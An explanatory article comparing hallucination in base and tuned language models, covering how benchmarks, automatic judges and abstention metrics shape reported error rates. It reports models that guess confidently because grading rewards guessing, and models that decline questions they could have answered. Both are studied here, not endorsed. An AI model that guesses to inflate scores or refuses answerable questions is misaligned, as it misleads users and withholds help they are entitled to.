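*Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, 2026) reports results for the base and tuned versions of two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The paper is mainly about diffusion language models, which fill in a whole passage over many steps instead of writing one token after another, and it uses these two ordinary models as a baseline. Guo and Tan tested the models with 5,000 short questions based on Wikipedia, 250 prompts for long answers, and 2,000 requests for information about species and medicines that don't exist. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers. All figures in the table are percentages, and the fourth row can be calculated from the first and third.

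| Measure | Llama 3 8B, base | Llama 3 8B, tuned | Qwen2.5 7B, base | Qwen2.5 7B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions: declined | 29 | 11 | 18 | 19 |
| Short questions: correct | 10 | 17 | 9 | 11 |
| Short questions: wrong, as a share of answers given | 86 | 81 | 89 | 87 |
| Short questions: wrong, as a share of all questions | 61 | 72 | 73 | 71 |
| Long answers: claims with support | 41 | 37 | 38 | 39 |
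| Nonexistent things treated as real | 73 | 96 | 94 | 80 |

The tuned Llama 3 8B was wrong in a smaller share of the answers it gave than the base model, but its error rate over all questions was higher, at 72% compared with 61%. It declined far fewer questions, so it gave more correct answers and more wrong ones. Qwen2.5 7B barely changed on either measure.

Tuning made Llama 3 8B much more likely to describe a species or medicine that doesn't exist, and made Qwen2.5 7B less likely to. Gemini's grading was fairly reliable, since it agreed with human annotators on 91 of 100 sampled answers to these requests. A low score is harder to interpret for a base model. The base Llama 3 8B, for example, may have avoided treating a medicine as real by writing about something else, without giving any sign that the name was unfamiliar.

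Guo and Tan left the tuned models out of their main analysis because differences in tuning hid the differences they wanted to study. Dream 7B, a diffusion model, shows how large this problem can be. Its base version treated 98.5% of the nonexistent things as real, and its tuned version only 48%. But the tuned version often replied that it couldn't provide information on medications, a response that would be just as likely for a real medicine, so the lower rate is not good evidence that it better recognizes the limits of its knowledge. In the long-answer test, 95% of the tuned version's claims had support, but it made only 23 claims in total, compared with 13,281 for the tuned Qwen model.

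The researchers also left out summarization and similar tasks, because these require a model to follow instructions, which it usually learns to do during tuning. This is a problem for any study of closed-domain hallucination, because a study can't measure how faithful a base model's summaries are if the model doesn't attempt them.

### Some base models may have learned from chatbots

Recent base models may have had some training as assistants, although all of these comparisons assume they have had none. ChatGPT's answers have spread across the web since its release in November 2022, and developers collect much of their pretraining text from the web. Developers can also deliberately add questions and answers to the pretraining data. A model trained on such text may still count as a base model because it has had no separate tuning stage.

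Refusal tests offer some indirect evidence of how much base models behave like assistants. In the post *Base LLMs refuse too*, base models refused 48% of harmful requests and chat models refused 90%. Both refused 3% of harmless requests. The base models' refusals may come from chatbot text in the pretraining data, though people also refuse requests in ordinary writing. The post therefore includes tests of the first LLaMA 7B, whose training data predates ChatGPT.

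If a base model has already learned to behave like an assistant, comparing it with its tuned version will understate the effect of assistant training as a whole. The comparison would still measure what the final tuning stage added. To measure the whole effect, researchers would need a base model whose pretraining data they could inspect for chatbot text and instruction data.

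## What do hallucination benchmarks measure?

Researchers who compare base and tuned models usually take their questions from a hallucination benchmark, a published set of prompts with rules for grading the answers. Each benchmark measures only part of a model's general tendency to make things up. Some test whether a model repeats popular myths, while others test whether it knows obscure facts, notices invented names or sticks to a supplied document. A model can do well on one and badly on another. Benchmark designers also tend to keep prompts that an existing model got wrong, which makes that model look worse than equally reliable models.

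### Popular misconceptions

TruthfulQA, by Lin and colleagues, tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, such as that coughing can stop a heart attack. A model with a high score avoids such myths but does not necessarily give the right answer. The score is also weak evidence about other kinds of error. When the researchers changed one to three words in a question to turn it into ordinary trivia, the largest models did well.

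Most of the models in the original tests, including GPT-3, were base models. By default, the researchers prompted them with a short list of trivia questions and answers. The largest GPT-3 model was truthful on 20% of the questions with this prompt, 58% with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness and 13% with one that encouraged falsehoods.

TruthfulQA also has multiple-choice versions, which are easier to grade. In the original multiple-choice version, the model never sees the options. The researchers compute the probability that the model assigns to each listed answer, and the score is the true answers' share of the total. If the true answers have a combined probability of 0.02 and the false ones 0.06, the model scores 25%. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so short answers have an advantage over long ones, whether or not they are true.

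Other versions show the model the options and ask it to pick one. If three options predict different kinds of bad luck after you break a mirror and a fourth says that nothing happens, a model could find the true answer by picking the odd one out. Offering only one true and one false answer removes this clue, but the model can still guess that the more skeptical answer is right.

TruthfulQA's questions and answers have been public since 2021. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue that the benchmark no longer separates good models from bad ones because it has ended up in their training data. They also found that some of its reference answers are wrong. Answers leaked into the pretraining data can help both a base model and its tuned version, but those leaked into the tuning data help only the tuned version. A recent tuned model's lead over its base model on TruthfulQA is therefore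 weak evidence that it hallucinates less, unless its developer has checked that the tuning data doesn't contain the questions.

### Short factual questions

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen et al., 2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 questions with short, undisputed answers. A typical question is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" OpenAI included a question only if two people independently arrived at the same answer and at least one of four answers from its models was wrong.

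A ChatGPT model compares each reply with the reference answer and marks the reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. The headline score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions answered correctly and the percentage of attempted questions answered correctly. A high score means the tested model can recall many obscure facts. Wei and colleagues tested eight released models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but no base models.

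SimpleQA's developers had another person answer 1,000 of its questions and estimated from the disagreements that about 3% of the benchmark was faulty. The most common causes were ambiguous questions and reputable sources that contradict each other. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports further problems. SimpleQA had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and almost a third of its answers were dates. The judge had also marked 2,111,532 as wrong for the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, because the reference answer was 2,111,578.

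Haas and colleagues at Google removed near-duplicates and disputed questions and accepted a range of values for many numerical answers, leaving 1,000 questions. The cleaning changed the scores even though the models stayed the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 rose from 54.0% to 58.4% as the researchers dropped disputed questions and widened the accepted ranges, then fell to 55.6% when they removed 73 questions that were too easy. In September 2025, that was the highest score among the 13 models they tested, all of which were tuned. GPT-5 was second with 52.3%.

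However, F1 doesn't measure how often a model hallucinates. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had an F1 of 28%, but Claude answered 16% of the questions incorrectly and Gemini 69%. Claude's rate was lower because it left most questions unanswered.

### Long answers split into claims

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) graded long answers claim by claim. They asked models for biographies of people with Wikipedia pages, split each answer into short claims and checked each claim against Wikipedia. An answer's precision is the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports. The FActScore is the average precision over all answers, leaving out prompts that the model declined. ChatGPT scored 58% in 2023, and its precision fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure.

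An unsupported claim isn't always false. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims from Perplexity, a chatbot with web search. Five were subjective, three were grading mistakes, and one involved an inconsistency within Wikipedia. For another seven, no single Wikipedia sentence clearly contradicted the claim, often because Wikipedia didn't mention something it probably would have if it were true.

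Irrelevant claims also lower the score. Human graders marked 14% of InstructGPT's claims as irrelevant, and all of these count as failures in its score of 42.5%. The study tested only tuned models, but a base model that kept writing past the end of the biography could score much lower under this rule, even if everything it added was true.

*HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to 10,923 prompts for nine kinds of task. When a model writes Python code, a program checks that the packages it imports exist. When it cites research papers, a program looks up the titles in a database. *HALOGEN* tested 14 models but did not test any base model alongside its own tuned version. GPT-4's hallucination score ranged from 4% to 86% depending on the task, so an average across tasks depends heavily on which tasks the designers include.

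The automatic checks are also narrow. A citation passes if the paper exists, even if the paper is unrelated to the claim. In one task, the model has to say whether a number is prime, but every number used is prime, so a model that always said yes would get a perfect score.

### How answer length changes the score

Giving a whole answer one label penalizes longer answers. Precision avoids this penalty only if every claim is equally likely to be right. Min and colleagues found that claims near the end of an answer were much less accurate than those near the beginning, so a model can raise its precision by stopping early. They suggest that accuracy falls because biographies open with facts that are common in the training data, such as nationality and profession, and because early mistakes lead to later ones.

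Suppose a model gets nine of its first ten claims right and five of its next ten. The table compares stopping after ten claims with continuing to twenty. F1@*K* combines precision with recall, so it also rewards coverage. Recall here is the number of supported claims divided by *K*, capped at 100%. *K* is the number of supported claims the designers think a good answer should contain.

| | Stops after 10 claims | Continues to 20 claims |
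|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 9 | 14 |
| Unsupported claims | 1 | 6 |
| Precision | 90% | 70% |
| F1@10 | 90% | 82% |
| F1@20 | 60% | 70% |
| F1@100 | 16% | 23% |

The short answer has higher precision but leaves out five true facts. It also has the higher F1 score when *K* is 10, but the long answer scores higher when *K* is 20 or 100. In Guo and Tan's tests of base models, Llama 3 8B likewise had slightly higher precision than Qwen2.5 7B, but Qwen had the higher F1@32, at 39% against 31%, because it produced more supported claims.

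LongFact, a collection of prompts that call for long, detailed answers, uses this kind of score. *FactAlign* (2024), which tests a tuning method for factual accuracy, sets *K* to 100 and asks the model for as many details and examples as possible, as is usual with LongFact. A high score means the model can write a lot with few errors. A base model may not follow the request for detail, so it could score lower for writing less, even if its claims were just as accurate.

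Models with the same precision can also differ widely in how many false statements they make. Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B are two tuned versions of the same base model, LLaMA 7B. Both had a precision of about 40% in Min and colleagues' tests, but Alpaca made about 17 claims per biography and Vicuna about 46, so roughly 10 claims per biography were unsupported for Alpaca and 27 for Vicuna. Vicuna's biographies would take much more work to correct, although they would also contain more correct information.

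### Things that don't exist

Another way to test for fabrication is to ask about something the designers made up. In an example from Bang and colleagues, a user asks about a nonexistent bookstore in Hong Kong, and the model describes its unique collection of novels. Their benchmark, HalluLens, includes a task of this kind, and a high score on it means the model doesn't describe invented things as real.

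A model could also get a high score by treating everything as unfamiliar, as the tuned version of Dream 7B partly did with medicines. HalluLens therefore includes short questions based on Wikipedia, all of which an ideal model would answer. Guo and Tan based their comparison of base and tuned models on this benchmark, so it's one of the few designs with published scores for both.

HalluLens (Bang et al.) defines hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data or the prompt, rather than as false output. If a model's training data ends in September 2023 and it says that the latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo, it's out of date but not hallucinating. Researchers rarely have access to a model's training data, so HalluLens assumes that the data included Wikipedia. For questions with real answers, the test is close to an ordinary fact check against Wikipedia.

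HalluLens generates new questions for each test so that models can't learn the answers in advance. But two models may then be tested on different questions, so the designers have to make sure the sets are about equally difficult.

### Sticking to a document

Benchmarks for closed-domain hallucination give the model a document and check whether the document supports the model's output. The software company Vectara runs the best-known one, a leaderboard that ranks models by how often their summaries contain unsupported material. A classifier called HHEM, trained to detect such material, grades the summaries. HALoGEN includes a similar task with 1,278 news articles, in which GPT-3.5 splits each summary into claims and decides whether the article supports them.

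A high score means that the model rarely adds anything to the text. It doesn't mean that the summary is useful, because a model that only copied the article's first sentence would make no errors. It also doesn't mean that the model is accurate when it answers from memory. Ravichander and colleagues found that models ranked similarly on summarizing and simplifying documents, but that their ranking on biographies imperfectly predicted their ranking on other tasks.

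This design suits chat models better than base models. If a base model continues the article instead of summarizing it, anything it adds counts as a hallucination.

### How often are automatic judges wrong?

Min and colleagues paid people about $4 to grade each biography, so most benchmarks use a language model as the judge. These judges are most reliable when the answer is short and can be compared with a reference answer. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded SimpleQA answers and disagreed with the judge on only two. When people checked the judge in HALoGEN, they agreed with it on 91% of claims from summaries and 92% of claims from simplified texts, but only 83% of answers about historical meetings that couldn't have happened.

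TruthfulQA's judge, the automatic grader that overrated InstructGPT, was less reliable on longer answers. Its ratings matched people's on 96% of the largest GPT-3's answers with the default prompt, but on only 80% when another prompt made the same model write at length. The judge marked one answer as false because it included a joke about the Loch Ness Monster before correctly naming the Atlantic salmon as the largest animal in the lake.

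An inaccurate automatic judge can also rank models in the wrong order. Human graders gave ChatGPT a FActScore of 58% and Perplexity 72%. One of the automatic judges that Min and colleagues tried nearly matched the human score for Perplexity but gave ChatGPT 75%, which put ChatGPT ahead. Their best judge for ChatGPT came within one point of the human score but underestimated Perplexity by ten points. Even a judge with an accurate average can get individual verdicts wrong, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out.

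Judge errors matter most when hallucinations are rare. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 5% of supported claims and misses 20% of unsupported ones. If 4% of a model's claims are unsupported, its measured hallucination rate will be 0.96 × 5% + 0.04 × 80%, or 8.0%. If only 2% are unsupported, the measured rate will be 6.5%. Halving the true rate therefore lowers the measured rate by only about a fifth. This makes small differences near the top of a leaderboard hard to interpret unless we know how often the judge makes each kind of mistake.

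### Choosing prompts that a model got wrong

A test that every model passes can't show which is more reliable, so designers look for questions that current models get wrong. This puts the models they use for the search at a disadvantage. Suppose that models A and B each give false answers to 10% of prompts, independently of each other. Out of 1,000 prompts, A fails on 100, and B fails on about 10 of those 100. If the designers search with A and keep only the 100 prompts it fails, the benchmark will give A an error rate of 100% and B an error rate of about 10%, although the two models are equally reliable. B's other failures, about 90, are among the 900 discarded prompts.

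The effect is usually smaller in practice, because models trained on similar text tend to fail on the same questions, and a model that answers randomly may get a question right the second time. It's still visible in TruthfulQA. Lin and colleagues tried their draft questions on the largest GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model. The table gives average truthfulness scores, from 0 to 1, for GPT-3 and for GPT-J, a much smaller open model that they didn't use to select questions. The scores for the 437 selected questions are calculated from the other two rows.

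| Questions | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| All 817 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 380 not tested on GPT-3 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| 437 selected using GPT-3 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

GPT-J looks more truthful than GPT-3 on the full test, but the two models are almost level on the questions that Lin and colleagues hadn't tested on GPT-3 beforehand. Even these questions may be slightly harder for GPT-3, because they wrote them after seeing where it failed.

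Something similar may have happened with SimpleQA Verified. When Haas and colleagues had to choose among similar questions, they preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. GPT-4o then scored 3.5 points lower than on the original SimpleQA, and two newer Claude models scored 4.0 and 4.4 points lower. OpenAI's o4-mini, which played no part in the selection, scored 2.9 points higher. The selection probably explains some of these changes, though removing duplicate and disputed questions may also have contributed.

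Selecting questions that a model got wrong biases a benchmark against that model, so a comparison of base and tuned models depends on which kind was used to select the questions. TruthfulQA selected questions that a base model got wrong, which favors its tuned versions. SimpleQA mostly used released GPT-4 models, which would put them at a disadvantage against their own base model. Wei and colleagues point out that SimpleQA was also difficult for Anthropic's models. This shows that the questions are hard in general, but the selection could still have affected GPT-4's score.

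### What the tests leave out

Selecting for difficulty also means that a benchmark's error rate isn't an estimate of how often a chatbot is wrong in ordinary use. One test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) started with questions that reflect the interests of many users, but kept only those that were challenging for models. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) adds that a fixed set of prompts is never the set that a particular user will write, and that developers can train their models to do well on it.

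These scores also don't reflect how much harm an error could do. FActScore gives every claim equal weight, so getting an actor's film wrong counts as much as getting a criminal conviction wrong. Lin and colleagues suspect that false answers about health or law are more likely to deceive people than false answers about proverbs or fairy tales, but TruthfulQA's overall score weights them equally. A model could therefore make fewer errors and still do more harm if the remaining errors were about drug doses.

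Most benchmarks also barely distinguish a confident error from a hedged one. In SimpleQA, a reply that names the wrong footballer counts as incorrect even if the model adds that it isn't sure. SimpleQA Verified has a similar rule, although a reply that lists several candidates without choosing one counts as not attempted. The difference can matter to users, because a warning gives them a reason to check. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of the reports included a measurement of whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

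People who use chatbots may care as much about verifiable sources and honest presentation as about accuracy. Müller and colleagues had 193 participants write prompts intended to provoke hallucinations and then rate the answers on a scale from −1 to 1. The average rating was 0.34 for factual accuracy, but only 0.18 for how easily they could verify the sources and 0.09 for whether the presentation was free of deception. The researchers didn't check the answers, so these ratings describe what participants perceived, not how often the models were wrong.

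Finally, many of these tests measure what a model can recall without looking anything up. Haas and colleagues report nearly perfect scores on SimpleQA Verified when models can use tools such as web search, so scores without tools are a poor guide to how a chatbot with search would do on the same questions. Search doesn't eliminate errors in long answers, though. Perplexity had web access in Min and colleagues' 2023 tests, and more than a quarter of its claims still failed the check. Its citations didn't help readers find the errors either, since 36% of the supported sentences and 38% of the unsupported ones had a citation.

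## How much of the reduction comes from declining to answer?

In OpenAI's clearest published example, most of the reduction in wrong answers came from declining to answer. A 2025 model gave about a third as many wrong answers as an earlier one, and slightly fewer right ones, because it declined to answer half of the questions. But both were chat models. In a 2024 comparison of base models with their tuned versions, the tuned versions declined less often and gave more wrong answers.

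### Four rates from the same results

Suppose a model answers C percent of the questions correctly, answers W percent wrongly and abstains on A percent, so that C + W + A = 100. Researchers calculate at least four rates from these numbers: accuracy, error rate, error per attempt, and a rate that some leaderboards call the hallucination rate. Kalai and colleagues published C, W and A for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, the set of obscure factual questions, when they announced their paper on why language models hallucinate. The other figures in the table are calculated from those three.

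| Measure | Formula | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | C | 22% | 24% |
| Error rate | W | 26% | 75% |
| Abstention rate | A | 52% | 1% |
| Error per attempt | W / (C + W) | 54% | 76% |
| "Hallucination rate" on some leaderboards | W / (W + A) | 33% | 99% |

Error per attempt is the share of the model's answers that are wrong. The last rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model either got wrong or declined to answer.

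The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, has an error rate 49 points lower than o4-mini's and an accuracy 2 points lower, so it gives far fewer false answers to these questions without giving more correct ones. When it does answer, it is still wrong more than half the time.

The newer model also seems to have declined questions selectively. If o4-mini had cut its attempts from 99 to 48 per hundred questions at random, it would have kept about 12 right answers and 36 wrong ones. The newer model had 22 right and 26 wrong. By this estimate, answering fewer questions accounts for about 39 points of the 49-point drop in wrong answers, and answering a better selection of questions for the other 10. The split is rough, because the two models may differ in which questions they can answer correctly.

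OpenAI tuned both of these models for chat, so the example illustrates the accounting and not the effect of chat tuning.

### Why tests reward guessing

A model that almost never abstains, like o4-mini, does well on most tests. Under right-or-wrong grading, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, and an abstention earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues show that guessing scores higher on average than abstaining whatever the model believes about the answer, because some reply always has a chance of earning the point. They checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies on a ten-point scale, but under its instructions an abstention may still score lower than a fair reply that contains a hallucination.

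Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the prompt and to penalize wrong answers accordingly. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) on average, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1 point, 75% gives 3 and 90% gives 9. (The paper has 2 for the 75% threshold, apparently a slip.)

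The penalty would reverse the ranking of OpenAI's two models. With a threshold of 50%, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score 22 − 26 = −4 and o4-mini 24 − 75 = −51. Both would score below a model that declined every question, which would get 0. The older model, o4-mini, would score higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini only with a threshold below about 4%. The test prompt included no penalty, though, and either model might have answered differently if it had.

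Kalai and colleagues therefore want the instructions to state the threshold. If the penalty for a wrong answer is hidden, the best policy depends on guessing its size. If the threshold is stated, the best policy is always to answer when the chance of being right exceeds it and abstain otherwise. They call this behavioral calibration. Testers can check for it by running the same questions at several thresholds, without asking the model for a probability. Kalai and colleagues also want to add thresholds to mainstream benchmarks, such as the software-repair test SWE-bench, because a few specialized hallucination tests can't offset the many that reward guessing.

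The arithmetic is sound, but the paper doesn't measure how much test scores influence the models that developers release. OpenAI concedes in its announcement that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. The example in the announcement shows that the incentive isn't decisive, since OpenAI released a model that declined 52% of SimpleQA questions when most leaderboards still ranked models by accuracy.

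### Did tuning make models decline less?

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, studied abstention in 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 from OpenAI's GPT series, Meta's LLaMA series and the open BLOOM project. Nine of the base models had an exact tuned counterpart, three in the Llama 2 generation and six in BLOOM.

The researchers tested the models on five kinds of task, including adding numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambling anagrams and naming the largest city within a given distance of another. They asked each question in 15 natural wordings at a temperature of 0. A program then classified about 4.2 million replies as correct, incorrect or avoidant.

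The tuned models gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, because they avoided far fewer questions. Their W/(W + A) was therefore higher. Zhou and colleagues call this tendency "ultracrepidarian", a word for people who give opinions on things they know nothing about. The models also didn't reliably avoid more questions as the questions got harder. The researchers point out that a model could say it can't add two 100-digit numbers, but the later models usually gave a wrong sum.

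This is weaker evidence that tuning increases hallucination than it appears, because "avoidant" includes refusals, hedged replies and any output that the program couldn't interpret as an answer. The base models' avoidant outputs were mostly of the last kind. A base model that responds to an addition problem with unrelated text isn't declining to answer because the sum is too hard. The researchers also found that some base models could do easy tasks only with carefully chosen prompts. The tuned models' avoidant outputs were more likely to state that the model didn't know the answer, but this wasn't consistent and didn't make up for the overall fall in avoidance.

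Some pairs are also better evidence about chat models than others. The six tuned BLOOM models had been trained on a collection of language tasks, without human feedback, while the Llama 2 chat models had been through RLHF. The shift from avoiding questions to answering them wrongly was less pronounced in the LLaMA family than in the GPT series.

Zhou and colleagues' finding is more worrying for users than for anyone comparing what the models know, because plausible wrong answers can fool people. In a second experiment, the researchers asked people to judge whether the models' outputs were correct. Participants often accepted wrong answers, even on questions they could see were difficult. They caught most of the errors only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where checking is simple.

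Newer results for base and tuned pairs are mixed. In Guo and Tan's 2026 tests on short Wikipedia questions, W/(W + A) rose from 68% for the base Llama 3 8B to 87% for its tuned version, which fits the earlier pattern. For Qwen2.5 7B, it barely changed, from 80% to 79%.

Among chat models, the trend toward answering everything has partly reversed. After publishing their paper, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of examples in which newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still attempted tasks beyond their abilities. They chose the examples to illustrate the problem, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often it occurs. But by 2025, gpt-5-thinking-mini was declining to answer about half of the questions in SimpleQA. This shows that a developer can produce a chat model that abstains often, but not that the model abstains more often than its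 own base model would with a good prompt.

### Accurate models with high hallucination rates

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes abstention results for many chat models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its benchmark of 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An agent built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources. The models must answer without web search and are told in the prompt that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer.

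The benchmark's main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This is Kalai and colleagues' scheme with a threshold of 50%, except that the prompt doesn't state the threshold. The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is W/(W + A), where A includes partly correct answers as well as abstentions.

The table shows four of the 36 models in the November 2025 results. Readers can calculate the last two columns from the first two, and the last column leaves out partly correct answers.

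| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |

In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of all the models because it declined so many questions. When it did answer, it was wrong about as often as GPT-5, whose hallucination rate was three times as high. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were the most accurate models, but both guessed on most of the questions they couldn't answer. A model that declined every question would have had a main score of zero and come fourth, because only three models scored above zero.

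If a model's hallucination rate is its wrong answers divided by its wrong answers plus abstentions, the rate can rise when the model learns something. Suppose a model gets 40 questions right, gets 30 wrong and abstains on 30. Its rate is 30/60, or 50%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it had declined, it gets 60 right, still gets 30 wrong and abstains on 10. Its rate is now 30/40, or 75%, although it gives no more wrong answers than before.

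The rate is also easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong. A news article, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, defines it as wrong answers divided by total answers, then reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Those figures can't both be shares of the same total, because they add up to more than 100%. With the correct definition, Gemini was wrong on about 40% of all questions. The article also reports 43% accuracy and a 58% hallucination rate for Claude Opus 4.5, which makes it wrong on about 33%.

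Which of those two models is better depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Gemini gave 11 more correct answers per hundred questions than Claude, and about 7 more wrong ones. Gemini scores higher if a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, but Claude scores higher if the confidence threshold for answering is above about 60%.

The models with the lowest hallucination rates don't necessarily answer many questions correctly. At one point in 2026, the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B. Kalai and colleagues had observed that a small model can identify its limits more easily. A model that can't answer any questions in Māori can decline them all, while one that can answer some has to estimate which ones it will get right.

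In October 2026, Artificial Analysis dropped questions that had become too easy, so the current scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that the most accurate model is now Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, at 68%. The model's main score of 46 implies that it gets about 22% of the questions wrong, for a hallucination rate of roughly 70%. So a model can still lead on accuracy while guessing at most of the questions it can't answer correctly.

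Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest main score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. These figures imply that it gets about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Per hundred questions, that is about 9 fewer correct answers than Claude Fable 5.1 and about 17 fewer wrong ones. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but isn't among the top three on the main score, so it can't be right on more than about 48% of the questions.

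### When declining withholds a right answer

None of the four rates shows whether a model declined questions it could have answered. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this by making models guess after each "I don't know". If the guess is right, the abstention counts as a wrongful refusal. This method somewhat overstates how often models wrongly refuse, because some correct guesses are lucky.

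The researchers tested three chat models on PopQA, a set of questions about less well-known subjects. In the first condition they only asked the questions, and in the second they also told the model to reply "I don't know" when uncertain. In the third they used their own method, also called I-CALM, in which they asked the model for a confidence rating, gave it five principles such as telling the truth, and told it how each outcome would be scored. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and an abstention earns 0.4. The table gives approximate results for GPT-5 mini per hundred questions, calculated from the published rates.

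| Prompt | Answered, right | Answered, wrong | Declined, guess right | Declined, guess wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 45 | 52 | 0 | 3 |
| "I don't know" allowed | 23 | 6 | 26 | 45 |
| I-CALM | 36 | 20 | 9 | 35 |

Allowing the model to say "I don't know" eliminated nearly nine-tenths of its wrong answers and half of its right ones. The model abstained more often on questions it would have got wrong, so the share of its remaining answers that were right rose from 47% to 78%. But more than a third of its abstentions were wrongful refusals.

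Given the same permission, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70% of the questions and kept 84% of the answers it would otherwise have got right, while the tuned Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2%. One sentence in the prompt could therefore change whether the base or the tuned model does better in a comparison.

Zong and colleagues think GPT-5 mini abstains too often with the simple permission. That judgment depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. Under I-CALM's own scoring, answering is worthwhile only with a better than 70% chance of being right, and GPT-5 mini would have earned about 45 points per hundred questions with the simple permission and 34 with I-CALM. I-CALM does better only if a wrong answer loses fewer points than a right one gains. Someone looking up a film's director might therefore prefer I-CALM, while someone checking a drug dose would probably accept the extra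 refusals that come with the simple permission.

The I-CALM results are also a partial test of Kalai and colleagues' proposal to announce the penalty. Changing the payoff for abstaining had the strongest effect on whether models answered, so models respond to stated stakes. But GPT-5 mini didn't follow the payoffs exactly. If it had answered only when it had a better than 70% chance of being right, more than 70% of its answers should have been correct, but only about 65% were.

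### Where do hedged answers count?

A model can also express doubt without declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues mention hedging, leaving out doubtful details and asking the user a question, and they concede that "correct", "wrong" and "I don't know" don't cover every response. Stating a precise probability isn't always a good substitute; their example is a model saying it's "1/365 certain" of somebody's birthday.

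Benchmarks that use the same three labels sometimes classify the same hedge differently. Jackson and colleagues give their grading model an example in which the reply says it doesn't know who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is the right answer, but the grader must mark the reply as not attempted. SimpleQA counts a wrong name as incorrect even if the reply hedges. Zhou and colleagues counted hedging as avoidance.

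Answers at the wrong level of detail cause a similar problem. When the reference answer is 24.8, AA-Omniscience marks 25 as partly correct. Partly correct answers don't count toward accuracy, but they lower the hallucination rate as much as abstentions do. A reply of "1.5" for version 1.5.0 of a software package counts as wrong.

These rules can change a model's measured hallucination rate even when its guesses stay the same. If a developer trained a model to introduce every doubtful guess with "I don't know, but it could be", the model's rate on AA-Omniscience would fall. Users would get a useful warning but still see the same wrong names.

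## Why do base models fabricate, and does tuning damage their calibration?

Base models make things up partly because pretraining rewards them for producing text like their training text, which is full of facts that follow no pattern. A tuned model doesn't have to imitate that text, so it can decline to answer and make fewer errors. But tuning, especially on people's preferences, often damages calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Researchers find more or less damage depending on how they measure confidence, and developers can often repair it.

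### From generating statements to judging them

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model whose probabilities don't separate true statements from false ones will also generate false ones. They divide all the plausible statements on a subject, such as birthdays, into a set V of true statements (valid) and a set E of false ones (errors). A base model gives each statement a probability, and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to E.

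The same model can also serve as a classifier. Half of the test statements are true ones from the training distribution, and half are false ones picked at random from E. The classifier labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements. The share of wrong labels is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". Kalai and colleagues show that

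err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the number of true statements divided by the number of false ones, so it is small when false statements far outnumber true ones. The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of the training distribution and the share of the model's output made up of statements above the 1/|E| threshold. If those statements make up 80% of the training distribution but 70% of what the model generates, δ is 0.1.

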